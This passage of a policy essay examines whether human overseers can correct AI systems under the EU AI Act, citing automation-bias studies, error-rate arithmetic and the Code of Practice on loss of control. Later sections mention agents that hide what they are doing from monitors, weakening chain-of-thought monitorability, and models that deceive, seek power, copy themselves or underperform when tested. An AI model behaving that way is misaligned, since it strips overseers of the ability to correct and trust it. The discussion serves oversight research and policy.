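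Schwemer and Koivisto go further, suggesting that human involvement under EU technology law may be largely symbolic. If people are poor at correcting machines, better job descriptions will not change that. The most convincing reply is that the Act does not rely on overseers alone. Providers must also manage risks, test accuracy and use suitable data, so human oversight is supposed to deal mainly with the risks that remain. This reply is weaker if a provider uses the overseer as an excuse to leave a known fault in the system.

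The draft standard's heading on testing for automation bias suggests a more practical answer. A provider could insert false scores into a trial and count how many the loan officers notice. That would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate, although experiments on human overseers suggest that many providers would get poor results.

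## Whether human overseers can correct AI systems

The AI Act's oversight duty protects people only if overseers notice a system's mistakes and correct them. Researchers have mostly tested this on people who review one recommendation at a time, such as a diagnosis or a list of job candidates. Their findings apply fairly directly to case A, the refused loan, and much less directly to case B, the software agent.

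### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective only if she has four things:

- causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk
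- self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while taking other relevant interests into account

A loan officer lacks causal power if the bank ignores her objections, whatever options her screen gives her. She lacks epistemic access if she sees the AI system's score but not the application. She lacks self-control if the work is too dull for anyone to stay focused on. If her bonus depends on how many files she closes, she may not want to find problems.

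Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. An employee who lacks any of these is therefore a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame. These conditions provide a fairly practical test for the "crumple zones" that worried the European ethics group.

Some working conditions can help or harm oversight. If the loan officer has to justify her decisions, she may read files more carefully. But if the bank demands a report only when she overrides the score, she may stop overriding it. Sterz and colleagues also share Havens's concern that people grow careless when a system runs reliably for a long time.

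### Experiments on people who review AI advice

Medical studies suggest that expertise does not prevent automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A clear list of reasons beside a wrong score might mislead a loan officer in the same way.

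The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on discrimination that came closer to case A. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate game, decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train systems to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" systems took gender and nationality into account, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems used neither gender nor nationality.

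Human oversight did not prevent discrimination in a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI system and 477 had advice from a generic one. They followed the generic systems as readily as the fair ones. Advice from a fair system reduced gender bias in their choices but not bias by nationality. Beforehand, 51 per cent had said that they preferred men and 60 per cent that they preferred Germans.

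The researchers told participants that relying on a generic system might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still no less likely to follow it than others were to follow a fair one, which is a bad sign for Article 14, under which overseers are supposed to "remain aware" of automation bias. However, only a few euros were at stake, and participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, whether or not the choice was fair. That limits what the experiment can show about someone whose only job is to prevent discrimination. But many loan officers are in much the same position as the participants. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants also put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

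Oversight helped at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 recruitment jobs there between April 2023 and July 2025. (Kaya works for the company.) For each job, an AI system recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could either check the list or skip it and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The paper compares women's chance of selection with men's as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances and a lower ratio means that women are under-represented.

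| How Jobindex selected candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| AI system's top candidates, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters' choices from the AI system's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters' own search, without the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters' choices from the list and their own search together | 0.854 |

Recruiters decided when to review the list, partly by how difficult a job seemed, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect different kinds of job. There is stronger evidence that reviewing the list helps. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters reviewed it, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the system's top candidates to 0.791 for those the recruiters picked from the list.

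The ratio measures equal chances, not whether recruiters found the best people, and Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire. Candidates' replies are slightly reassuring because they were no less positive when the selection was more balanced.

The recruiters at Jobindex probably did better than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment because they could look for candidates the system had missed and decide the shortlist themselves. The company had also removed names, photographs and gender from the search results. Selections became more balanced as recruiters looked more closely. When they searched without the list, the ratio rose from 0.687 among the candidates they saw to 0.813 among those they contacted.

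### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can also reverse decisions that were right. In an example with invented figures, a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer checks all of them and corrects 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 120. She also wrongly reverses 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 294 errors and brings the total to 414.

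To reduce the total number of errors, the overseer would have to add fewer than the 80 she removes. She would therefore have to wrongly reverse fewer than 80 of the 9,800 correct decisions, or about 0.8 per cent. At a rate of 3 per cent, she would add 294 errors, which is more than she would remove even if she caught all 200 of the original ones.

Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if *w* is less than *ce*/(1 − *e*). This limit falls as the system improves. If 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the limit would be 10 per cent, and the same reviewer would reduce the errors to 1,440. She is therefore most useful when the system makes many errors, and the bank should probably not be using such a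 system at all.

Counting errors treats them as equally harmful, which they may not be. The overseer still reduces total harm if the errors she corrects would have done, on average, more than about 3.7 times as much harm as the errors she adds. That could be true if she mostly prevents people from losing a home and her own mistakes mostly cost the bank small sums.

The example also assumes that somebody knows which decisions are wrong, but a bank cannot know this about the applicants it refused. Fairness is even harder to judge. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a provider may measure fairness with statistics, while EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition. Without agreement on the right result, it is difficult to show that automation bias led an overseer to the wrong one.

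### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An organisation can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. People with real discretion often use it badly. American judges, for example, frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The policies that call for meaningful input do not define it.

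Green also objects that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score cannot improve sentencing if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

Oversight can also shift the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

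The evidence on human performance is a little less one-sided than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues call it mixed, and the Jobindex results have since added a large example in which human review helped. Much also depends on whether people using an algorithm are compared with people alone or with the algorithm alone. Green accepts that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people are bad at deciding when to depart from that advice. A bank might therefore get better decisions from an officer with a score than from an officer alone, and still better ones from the score alone.

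The claim that human oversight legitimises bad systems rests on examples of officials using human discretion as a defence. These examples do not show how many systems governments would have rejected if they had been unable to promise oversight. Still, the incentive is easy to see. A bank that knows its credit score is unreliable for recent immigrants can tell its staff to be careful instead of making an expensive repair.

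Green does not want to leave decisions to machines, and proposes "institutional oversight", under which a public agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision. If the agency planned to rely on human overseers, it would need evidence that they could do the job, usually from experiments with lay people and then with the staff concerned. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the plan before the agency used the system. Asilomar principle 16 leaves "humans" to choose whether to delegate decisions. Green's proposal returns to that question and would make an organisation defend its answer. Elected bodies will not vote on a bank's software, but a banking supervisor could ask the bank for the same evidence.

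Another reply is that human involvement can be justified even if it does not reduce errors. *Better together* (2025) describes it as a normative and political choice, which people might still make if machines could do all the overseeing. This argument is persuasive when an applicant wants someone to listen to her, for the reasons discussed under dignity. It does not help a bank that tells the public its reviewers catch mistakes, because that is a factual claim the bank should be able to support.

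### The EDPS's twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from a practical angle. It listed twelve assumptions it considers wrong or too optimistic and illustrated each with a case.

| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
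| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a tool's risk score |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
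| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic flight-control system |
| Operators have suitable means to override the system | Advisers in Polish job centres were overworked, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice misled clinicians |
| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
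| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training to interpret risk scores |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was watching television on her phone |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets for the number of debt notices |

One case for each assumption shows that the assumption can fail, but not how often. Some of these systems also used fixed rules rather than AI. But the cases help explain why a rule such as Article 14 may achieve less than its wording suggests. Two of them involved problems that better screens would not have solved. In Poland, job-centre advisers had the formal power to override the system, so a regulator who read only the rules would have found nothing missing. In Australia, officials could in theory have stopped wrongful debt notices, but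 management wanted more notices.

### Repairing oversight by design

Many critics of current practice think that better design would make oversight work. Their simplest suggestion is to have the person assess the case first. A loan officer, for example, would read the application and record her own view before seeing the score, as some radiologists already do with AI readings. Green also finds this promising. But it takes longer, and a bank that bought the system to save time may not want it.

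Another remedy comes from airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and gives them practice with mistakes. A bank could insert false scores into daily work, as well as in a trial before launch, and count how often staff reversed correct scores.

The rate at which overseers agree with an AI system is hard to interpret on its own. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Planting errors in the recommendations would help to show whether police judge them or merely accept them.

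Designers can also choose which decisions people see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this method has made the combined decisions of the person and the system more accurate.

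The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, much as the AI Act requires for biometric matches. To illustrate the possible effect of both changes, we assume that the reviewer in the earlier example still corrects 40 per cent of the errors she sees and wrongly reverses 3 per cent of the correct decisions.

| Arrangement | Errors removed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
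| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer checks all 10,000 decisions | 80 | 294 | 414 |
| One reviewer checks the 1,000 least certain decisions, which contain 150 of the errors | 60 | About 26 | About 166 |
| Two reviewers check everything, and a reversal needs both | 32 | About 9 | About 177 |

Both arrangements make a harmful review useful without making the reviewer better at her job, but each depends on an optimistic assumption. The selection works only if the system is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the EDPS warns that systems often cannot judge their own limits. The calculation for two reviewers assumes they make mistakes independently. If both see the same misleading score first, they may well make the same mistake.

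Whether overseers can correct an AI system depends at least as much on the organisation as on the software. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), overseers should know that they may override the system, and doing so should not harm their careers when managers measure how fast they work. Training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework that begins with the task, its risks and the system's level of autonomy. In its hiring example, a system scores recorded interviews, and the stated risk is that it rates some applicants below their real suitability. An overseer given this description at least knows to check for scores that are too low.

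After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommended fairer systems, clear guidance on when to override them, and feedback to decision-makers about their own possible biases. The experiment only partly supports the recommendation for fairer systems, because advice from a fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

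The EDPS also presents Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes from the start that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well the oversight works, and courts could hold the organisations to account. The proposal is very close to Green's institutional oversight, so critics and designers of human oversight agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest.

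They still disagree about how much design can achieve. Green doubts that training can eliminate automation bias, and points out that judging a machine's prediction is often harder than making one's own. He also argues that good oversight could help keep an unjust system in use. If a bank used an accurate score to find desperate borrowers and charge them more, a reviewer who corrected the score's errors would only make the practice more efficient. Better design cannot fix this problem, because the fault lies in what the bank uses the system to do.

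### What carries over to the software agent

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight were designed for classifiers, which sort cases into categories and pass the results to a person. The scoring system in case A is a classifier. The agent in case B acts on its own conclusions, and its next step may depend on the last one having already taken effect.

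The number of steps alone makes checking them all impractical. If the agent took 10,000 steps a day and each check lasted one minute, the company would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If they wrongly undid 3 per cent of correct steps, the illustrative rate, they would reverse nearly 300 a day, which might leave some updates half installed.

A count of errors is also less informative for agents, because the harm from one step can depend on a later one. Wrongly refusing an application harms one applicant, whereas a small change to access rights may do nothing until the agent uses it a week later to delete the customer records. Someone who reviewed each step separately could approve the change and the deletion, because each might look reasonable alone.

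The company would therefore need software that watches the agent and selects what people should see. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) describes triggering automatic safeguards or human review as one purpose of monitoring. Using a monitor to trigger human review resembles sending only uncertain loan applications to an officer, and it has a similar weakness. Green notes that automation bias includes failing to act because the machine gave no alert. If engineers come to trust the monitor, they will probably overlook the problems it fails to flag.

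Monitoring also depends on how the agent behaves, since an agent that resisted correction might hide what it was doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI similarly expect that the reasoning a model writes out as it works will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

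These findings concern the evidence that reaches overseers, while the experiments with doctors and recruiters concern what people do with it. Oversight can therefore fail because an engineer never receives a warning or because she misjudges a clear one. Neither report shows that monitoring has stopped working, and a company would be foolish to give it up. But it would be equally unwise to give an agent more authority on the assumption that someone will notice if it goes wrong.

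Oversight of an agent can also start before a review of its steps and continue after it. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before use, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. In case B, the company could test the agent on copies of the company's systems before giving it real access, and keep logs that the agent cannot alter. But it should not expect these methods to remain as effective as they are now. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, used 25 expert interviews to assess how all three kinds of oversight might change, and UK AISI concluded that their foundations would probably erode without effective countermeasures.

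Some of the remedies for case A also apply here. The company could require two engineers to approve any deletion of customer data or change to access rights, and occasionally test them by planting a harmful request. The engineers would read perhaps a dozen requests a day instead of thousands of steps. The rule would not depend on the agent to report its own doubts, or on a monitor to recognise bad behaviour. Like the company's other restrictions, though, it would work only if the agent could not change it.

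## Whether the change of meaning displaced the concern about losing control

People often fail to correct systems that advise them, and the evidence they would need to monitor more capable systems is getting weaker. It would therefore matter if policymakers had come to rely on human oversight at the expense of rules against losing control. The argument that they did so has four premises:

1. Asilomar principle 16 expressed a concern about losing control of capable AI systems.
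2. Later texts narrowed human control to decisions about individuals.
3. This narrowing removed the concern about losing control from official texts.
4. Its removal weakened or delayed policy on capable systems.

### The worry behind principle 16

The first premise holds for passive loss of control but not for active loss of control, which the Asilomar list covers mainly in principle 10, on value alignment, and principle 22, on self-improving systems.

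A defender of the argument could restate the premise to refer to the whole list, which certainly expressed both worries. But the second premise would then explain less. If European advisers adopted the idea of human control but wrote nothing about self-improving systems, they omitted a topic rather than changing the meaning of a term. An omitted topic needs its own rule, and restoring the Asilomar sense of "human control" would not supply one.

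### How far the later texts narrowed human control

| Text | Who decides | About what | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (adopted 2016) | The organisation, if it has a legal ground; a human reviewer if the person asks | Solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person | Before use and after the decision | Binding law |
| Asilomar principle 16 (2017) | "Humans" | How and whether to delegate any decision | Before use | Voluntary |
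| European ethics group (2018) | Individuals and users, with citizens debating the rules | Delegating decisions and actions | Before and during use | Expert advice |
| Expert Group guidelines (2019) | People in the organisation | A system's operation and, under human-in-command, whether to use it | Mostly during use | Voluntary |
| OECD Recommendation (2019) | Organisations with an active role | "Human determination", as one possible safeguard | Unspecified | Political commitment |
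| OECD Recommendation (2024) | Organisations with an active role | Oversight against misuse, and ways to override harmful systems | Mostly during use | Political commitment |
| AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | Overseers whom the deployer appoints | The output and operation of high-risk systems | During use | Binding law, in stages |

The second premise is too strong as a statement about what the texts cover. Only Article 22 is confined to decisions about individuals, and it predates the Asilomar list. The Expert Group also wanted oversight to prevent "other adverse effects", the OECD's override provision covers any system that risks undue harm, and Article 14 protects health and safety as well as rights.

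The timing changed more consistently. Principle 16 is about the choice people make before they use a system, whereas the later texts are mostly about what people do once it is running. This change matters much more in case B, the software agent, than in case A, the refused loan.

The second premise is more accurate as a description of emphasis. In January 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 36 sets of AI principles, including the Asilomar list. They sorted the contents into eight themes, one of which, "Human Control of Technology", appeared in 69 per cent of the documents. They summarised this theme as a requirement that important decisions remain subject to human review, and divided it into human review of an automated decision, the ability to opt out of one, and a category for other or unspecified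 forms of control.

Review and opting out both serve a person affected by a particular decision. The Asilomar wording fits only the remaining category. By 2020, then, "human control" had commonly come to suggest someone checking a decision. But the survey compares documents side by side, and does not show that any of their drafters started from the Asilomar meaning and then narrowed it.

Later scholarship moved human control further from its Asilomar form. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the AI Act that builds on the survey's themes, made human control part of a broader principle called "Automation Level". This is a scale of how far a system acts by itself and how far people intervene. A bank could use the scale to describe its scoring system, but it would not help the bank decide whether to score applicants by machine.

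### Koulu's reading of oversight as fear

Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, doubts that the fear of losing control ever left European policy. In *Human Control over Automation* (2020), she argued that the emphasis on human oversight itself reflects that fear, which policymakers framed as an ethical matter.

Koulu's method comes from the political theorist Carol Bacchi, who works backwards from a policy's solution to the problem it implies. If the solution is a human in control, the implied problem is a machine that might be out of control. Koulu applied the method to the Commission's 2018 AI strategy, the Expert Group's final guidelines, and a Commission communication of April 2019 that repeated much of the guidelines.

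Much of her evidence is grammatical. In these texts AI systems analyse their environment, take actions and may manipulate or "herd" people. The texts hardly mention the developers who build the systems or the organisations that buy them, and people appear mainly as an abstract human whose autonomy is in danger or who keeps the machine in check. A text about case A in this style would describe a scoring system that threatens the applicant's autonomy and leave out the managers who bought the system and chose the threshold.

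Koulu traces the underlying division between people and machines to post-war research on aviation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed 11 statements about what each does better. People were supposed to be better at judgement and improvisation, and machines at speed and computation. The American space programme later kept astronauts in the loop partly for political reasons, because a pilot at the controls contrasted well with the supposedly over-automated Soviet programme. Keeping a human in the loop has thus long served purposes other than safety. Koulu thinks it serves in EU policy to make automated decisions seem legitimate.

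If she is right, the third premise is false, because the fear remained in official texts in another form. But on her account, oversight would calm the fear without doing much about the danger, and readers of the guidelines might believe that somebody had dealt with the danger.

The grammatical evidence is rather weak, since engineers write that a pump has failed without attributing intentions to it. The fear in Koulu's examples is also mostly that AI will manipulate its users, not that nobody will be able to switch it off. She asks whether the texts reflect public discussion of the dangers of "strong" general AI, but does not answer the question.

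The Expert Group's history only partly fits Koulu's reading. She analysed the final guidelines, from which the group had cut most of the passage on longer-term concerns. If everyone had used oversight to express the same fear, it is hard to see why members fought over that passage until the last hour. Koulu could fairly reply that she examines what a text implies, not what its writers felt, but then her method cannot show why the concern took the form it did.

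Her second article that year, *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020), is more persuasive. It explains why lawmakers like oversight even though people are poor at it. Legal institutions already work through human decision-makers, so adding an overseer requires little change. Oversight is also easy to verify, because a log can record that somebody pressed the button. She warns that oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation but protects nobody.

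Drawing on the legal scholar Karen Yeung, Koulu argues in the same article that the focus on oversight does leave out some effects of automation, those that build up across a whole society and over generations. The Commission's report on safety and liability, published with its 2020 White Paper, dealt with AI risks largely through consumer protection and product liability. Those fields of law are poorly suited to harm that no single product causes.

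Koulu's examples from the early computerisation of offices show how this can happen. In a 1974 study, Kenneth Laudon found that when an outside authority set the goals of a computer project in public administration, the project tended to focus on cutting costs, central control and surveillance of staff. When the organisation set its own goals, it tended to improve the quality of its work. In 1988, Shoshana Zuboff described how automation broke skilled jobs into tasks that required no prior skill, and how workers lost their sense of control. Koulu concludes that decisions move "upstream" to the people who design the system.

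This is passive loss of control within an office. In case A, the loan officers could lose their discretion to whoever selected the model's variables, even though an officer still signs each letter. Requiring someone to oversee the score would not necessarily prevent this and might conceal it. So the narrowing did weaken protection, mainly against the gradual loss of control that principle 16 addressed.

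### Whether the narrowing removed the concern

Active loss of control largely disappeared from the official texts for several years. Of the European and OECD documents published between 2018 and 2023, the Expert Group's final guidelines come closest to discussing it, in one short paragraph on longer-term concerns. The pattern extended beyond Europe. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) found that AI principles documents systematically overlook future systems and the risks of increased capabilities.

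But the narrowing did not necessarily cause the omission. The Asilomar list contains a mild principle on delegation alongside strict ones on self-improving systems, so a text can include both. The Expert Group's draft also included both, and when the group cut the passage on longer-term concerns, it was not because oversight had taken its place.

The OECD would probably have left out self-improving AI even if it had copied Asilomar principle 16 word for word, because it found the word "ethics" too vague for its principles. In a 2024 blog post, the OECD explained that ethical values vary between cultures, so it chose more specific terms such as "fairness" and "transparency". In the same post, it preferred tangible risks to hypothetical ones.

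One can also argue that the language of rights preserved part of the idea of control, because policymakers used it to make enforceable the part of the problem that the law could already handle. A court can determine whether a bank's reviewer had the authority to grant a loan, but in 2019 no court could have determined whether humanity was keeping control of its machines, and few governments would have asked one to.

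That is convincing for case A, where judges have since decided what counts as an automated decision and what the applicant may learn about it. In case B, the agent usually infringes no individual's right, so nobody can bring the claim. Koulu also warns that once oversight turns from a policy into a legal concept, lawyers can argue about how to apply it but have much less room to argue that it does not work.

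The rights approach could have been applied more widely. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that Catelijne Muller, the advocate of human-in-command, helped to found, published *Trustworthiness of GPAI* in 2024. It recommended that the EU base its code for general-purpose models on the Expert Group's seven requirements, including human oversight. ALLAI described a "homogeneity problem" in which errors spread and become embedded as fewer models inform more decisions. If every bank in a city relied on the same model, they might all refuse the woman in case A for the same mistaken reason, and no single bank's reviewer would notice the pattern.

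ALLAI thus started from ordinary decisions and arrived at a risk to society. The code is instead structured around the dangers of the most capable models.

### Control and alignment in the AI Act

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists dangers to which "international approaches" had drawn attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU issued at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, about five weeks before negotiators agreed on the Act. The phrase very probably came from that summit, which was about highly capable AI, and not from the European work on oversight.

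*Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) also mentions both the capacity to control physical systems and models that make copies of themselves. Asilomar principle 22 had already named self-copying systems in 2017.

The binding duties are in the Act's articles on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A risk is systemic if it is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products and services that use the model.

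Providers of these models have to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. *Recital 114*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, specifies that they should test a model particularly before first putting it on the market. *Recital 115* in the same copy explains that they must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

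The duties apply because of the model's capabilities, whether or not it makes decisions about anyone, while Article 14 applies because of a system's intended purpose.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how a provider should assess a risk such as loss of control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments that providers can adopt to show that they comply with the Act. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

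The Code adds that loss of control may arise from misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, self-copying, self-improvement, or the model's creating or improving other AI. Most of the first four belong under Asilomar principle 10, and self-copying and self-improvement belong under principle 22. The last is close to a footnote about an AI system that develops its own successor, which the Expert Group dropped in 2019. Six years later, providers that sign the Code have to assess that possibility for every model it covers.

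Loss of control is one of four risks that providers must always assess, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For loss of control, a provider has to do the following:

1. Describe in a written framework how it will manage the risk, and give the framework to the AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules.
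2. Develop scenarios in which people lose control of the model.
3. Test what the model can do and how it tends to behave, including with open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and decide whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin.
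5. Proceed with developing, marketing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.
6. Explain the decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market, and generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.
7. Monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

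Some of the details go well beyond Article 14, which does not cover systems that work against their overseers. The safety margin must allow for the possibility that someone or something will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues include AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees. Their definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. Providers should also tell the AI Office about developments that affect their safeguards, for example if people become less able to follow a model's written reasoning. UK AISI's findings on monitoring suggest that this will happen often.

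The Code lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of risk, alongside access to tools and the number of users. The Expert Group had treated oversight as the requirement and longer-term risks as an afterthought. In the Code, loss of control is the main subject, and weak oversight is one factor that may contribute to it.

The Code deals much less with passive loss of control. Its definition would cover people who can no longer direct a model because they depend on it, but all the causes it names are behaviours or abilities of the model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes concerns ranging from a model's rapid escape to gradual disempowerment, and the Code concentrates on rapid escape. A provider could add a scenario about dependence, but the Code contains no instruction to do so. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour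 in AI, complains that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means.

Providers also have considerable discretion. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they have to justify them. They can reduce some of their work if a new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", which can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but an older model may qualify without having gone through the full assessment.

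### Signatories and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind providers whether or not they sign. When it announced the Code, the European Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that show compliance by other means. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and notes that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

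The chapter on safety and security applies to few companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's chairs said they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave providers a year before the Commission could enforce them. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

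As of early December 2026, the Commission has therefore had its powers for only four months. That is a short time to request documents, test a model and hear a provider's defence, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will apply the rules on loss of control. Outsiders may find this hard to judge later as well, because the full reports go to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

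### Whether policy came later or weaker

More than eight years passed between the Asilomar conference and the first EU duties on loss of control. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the Council added them during negotiations. So the fourth premise is right that policy came late, but the delay does not show what caused it.

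The United States, a rough comparison, has no general federal right like Article 22 and no federal law like Article 14 requiring human oversight. If the European focus on individual decisions had been the main obstacle to addressing loss of control, we might expect American legislators to have addressed it sooner. Apollo Research names three recent legal texts that address it: the EU's Code, California's Senate Bill 53, and a federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The Californian bill became law in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. The comparison proves little, because American legislators are slow to regulate technology for many other reasons, but it does not support the fourth premise.

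The work on oversight may even have helped. Because the Commission had already proposed a law on high-risk systems, negotiators could add a chapter on general-purpose models to it instead of starting a separate law from the beginning.

Stronger principles would probably not have achieved much either. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* observes that most statements of AI principles have no technical agenda or policy proposal for carrying them out. It makes an exception for documents from industry and government, though, and the Expert Group's guidelines clearly did influence legislation. The Commission took up the group's requirements, so if the control of self-improving systems had been one of them, the Commission might have included something on it in 2021. A longer passage among the closing examples would probably have made no difference.

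The claim that policy became weaker is easier to defend than the claim that it came late. The EU's rules on human oversight now cover systems with particular purposes, while its separate rules on loss of control cover the developers of a few models. A company that gives a capable agent wide powers may fall under neither set.

### Which duties reach the software agent

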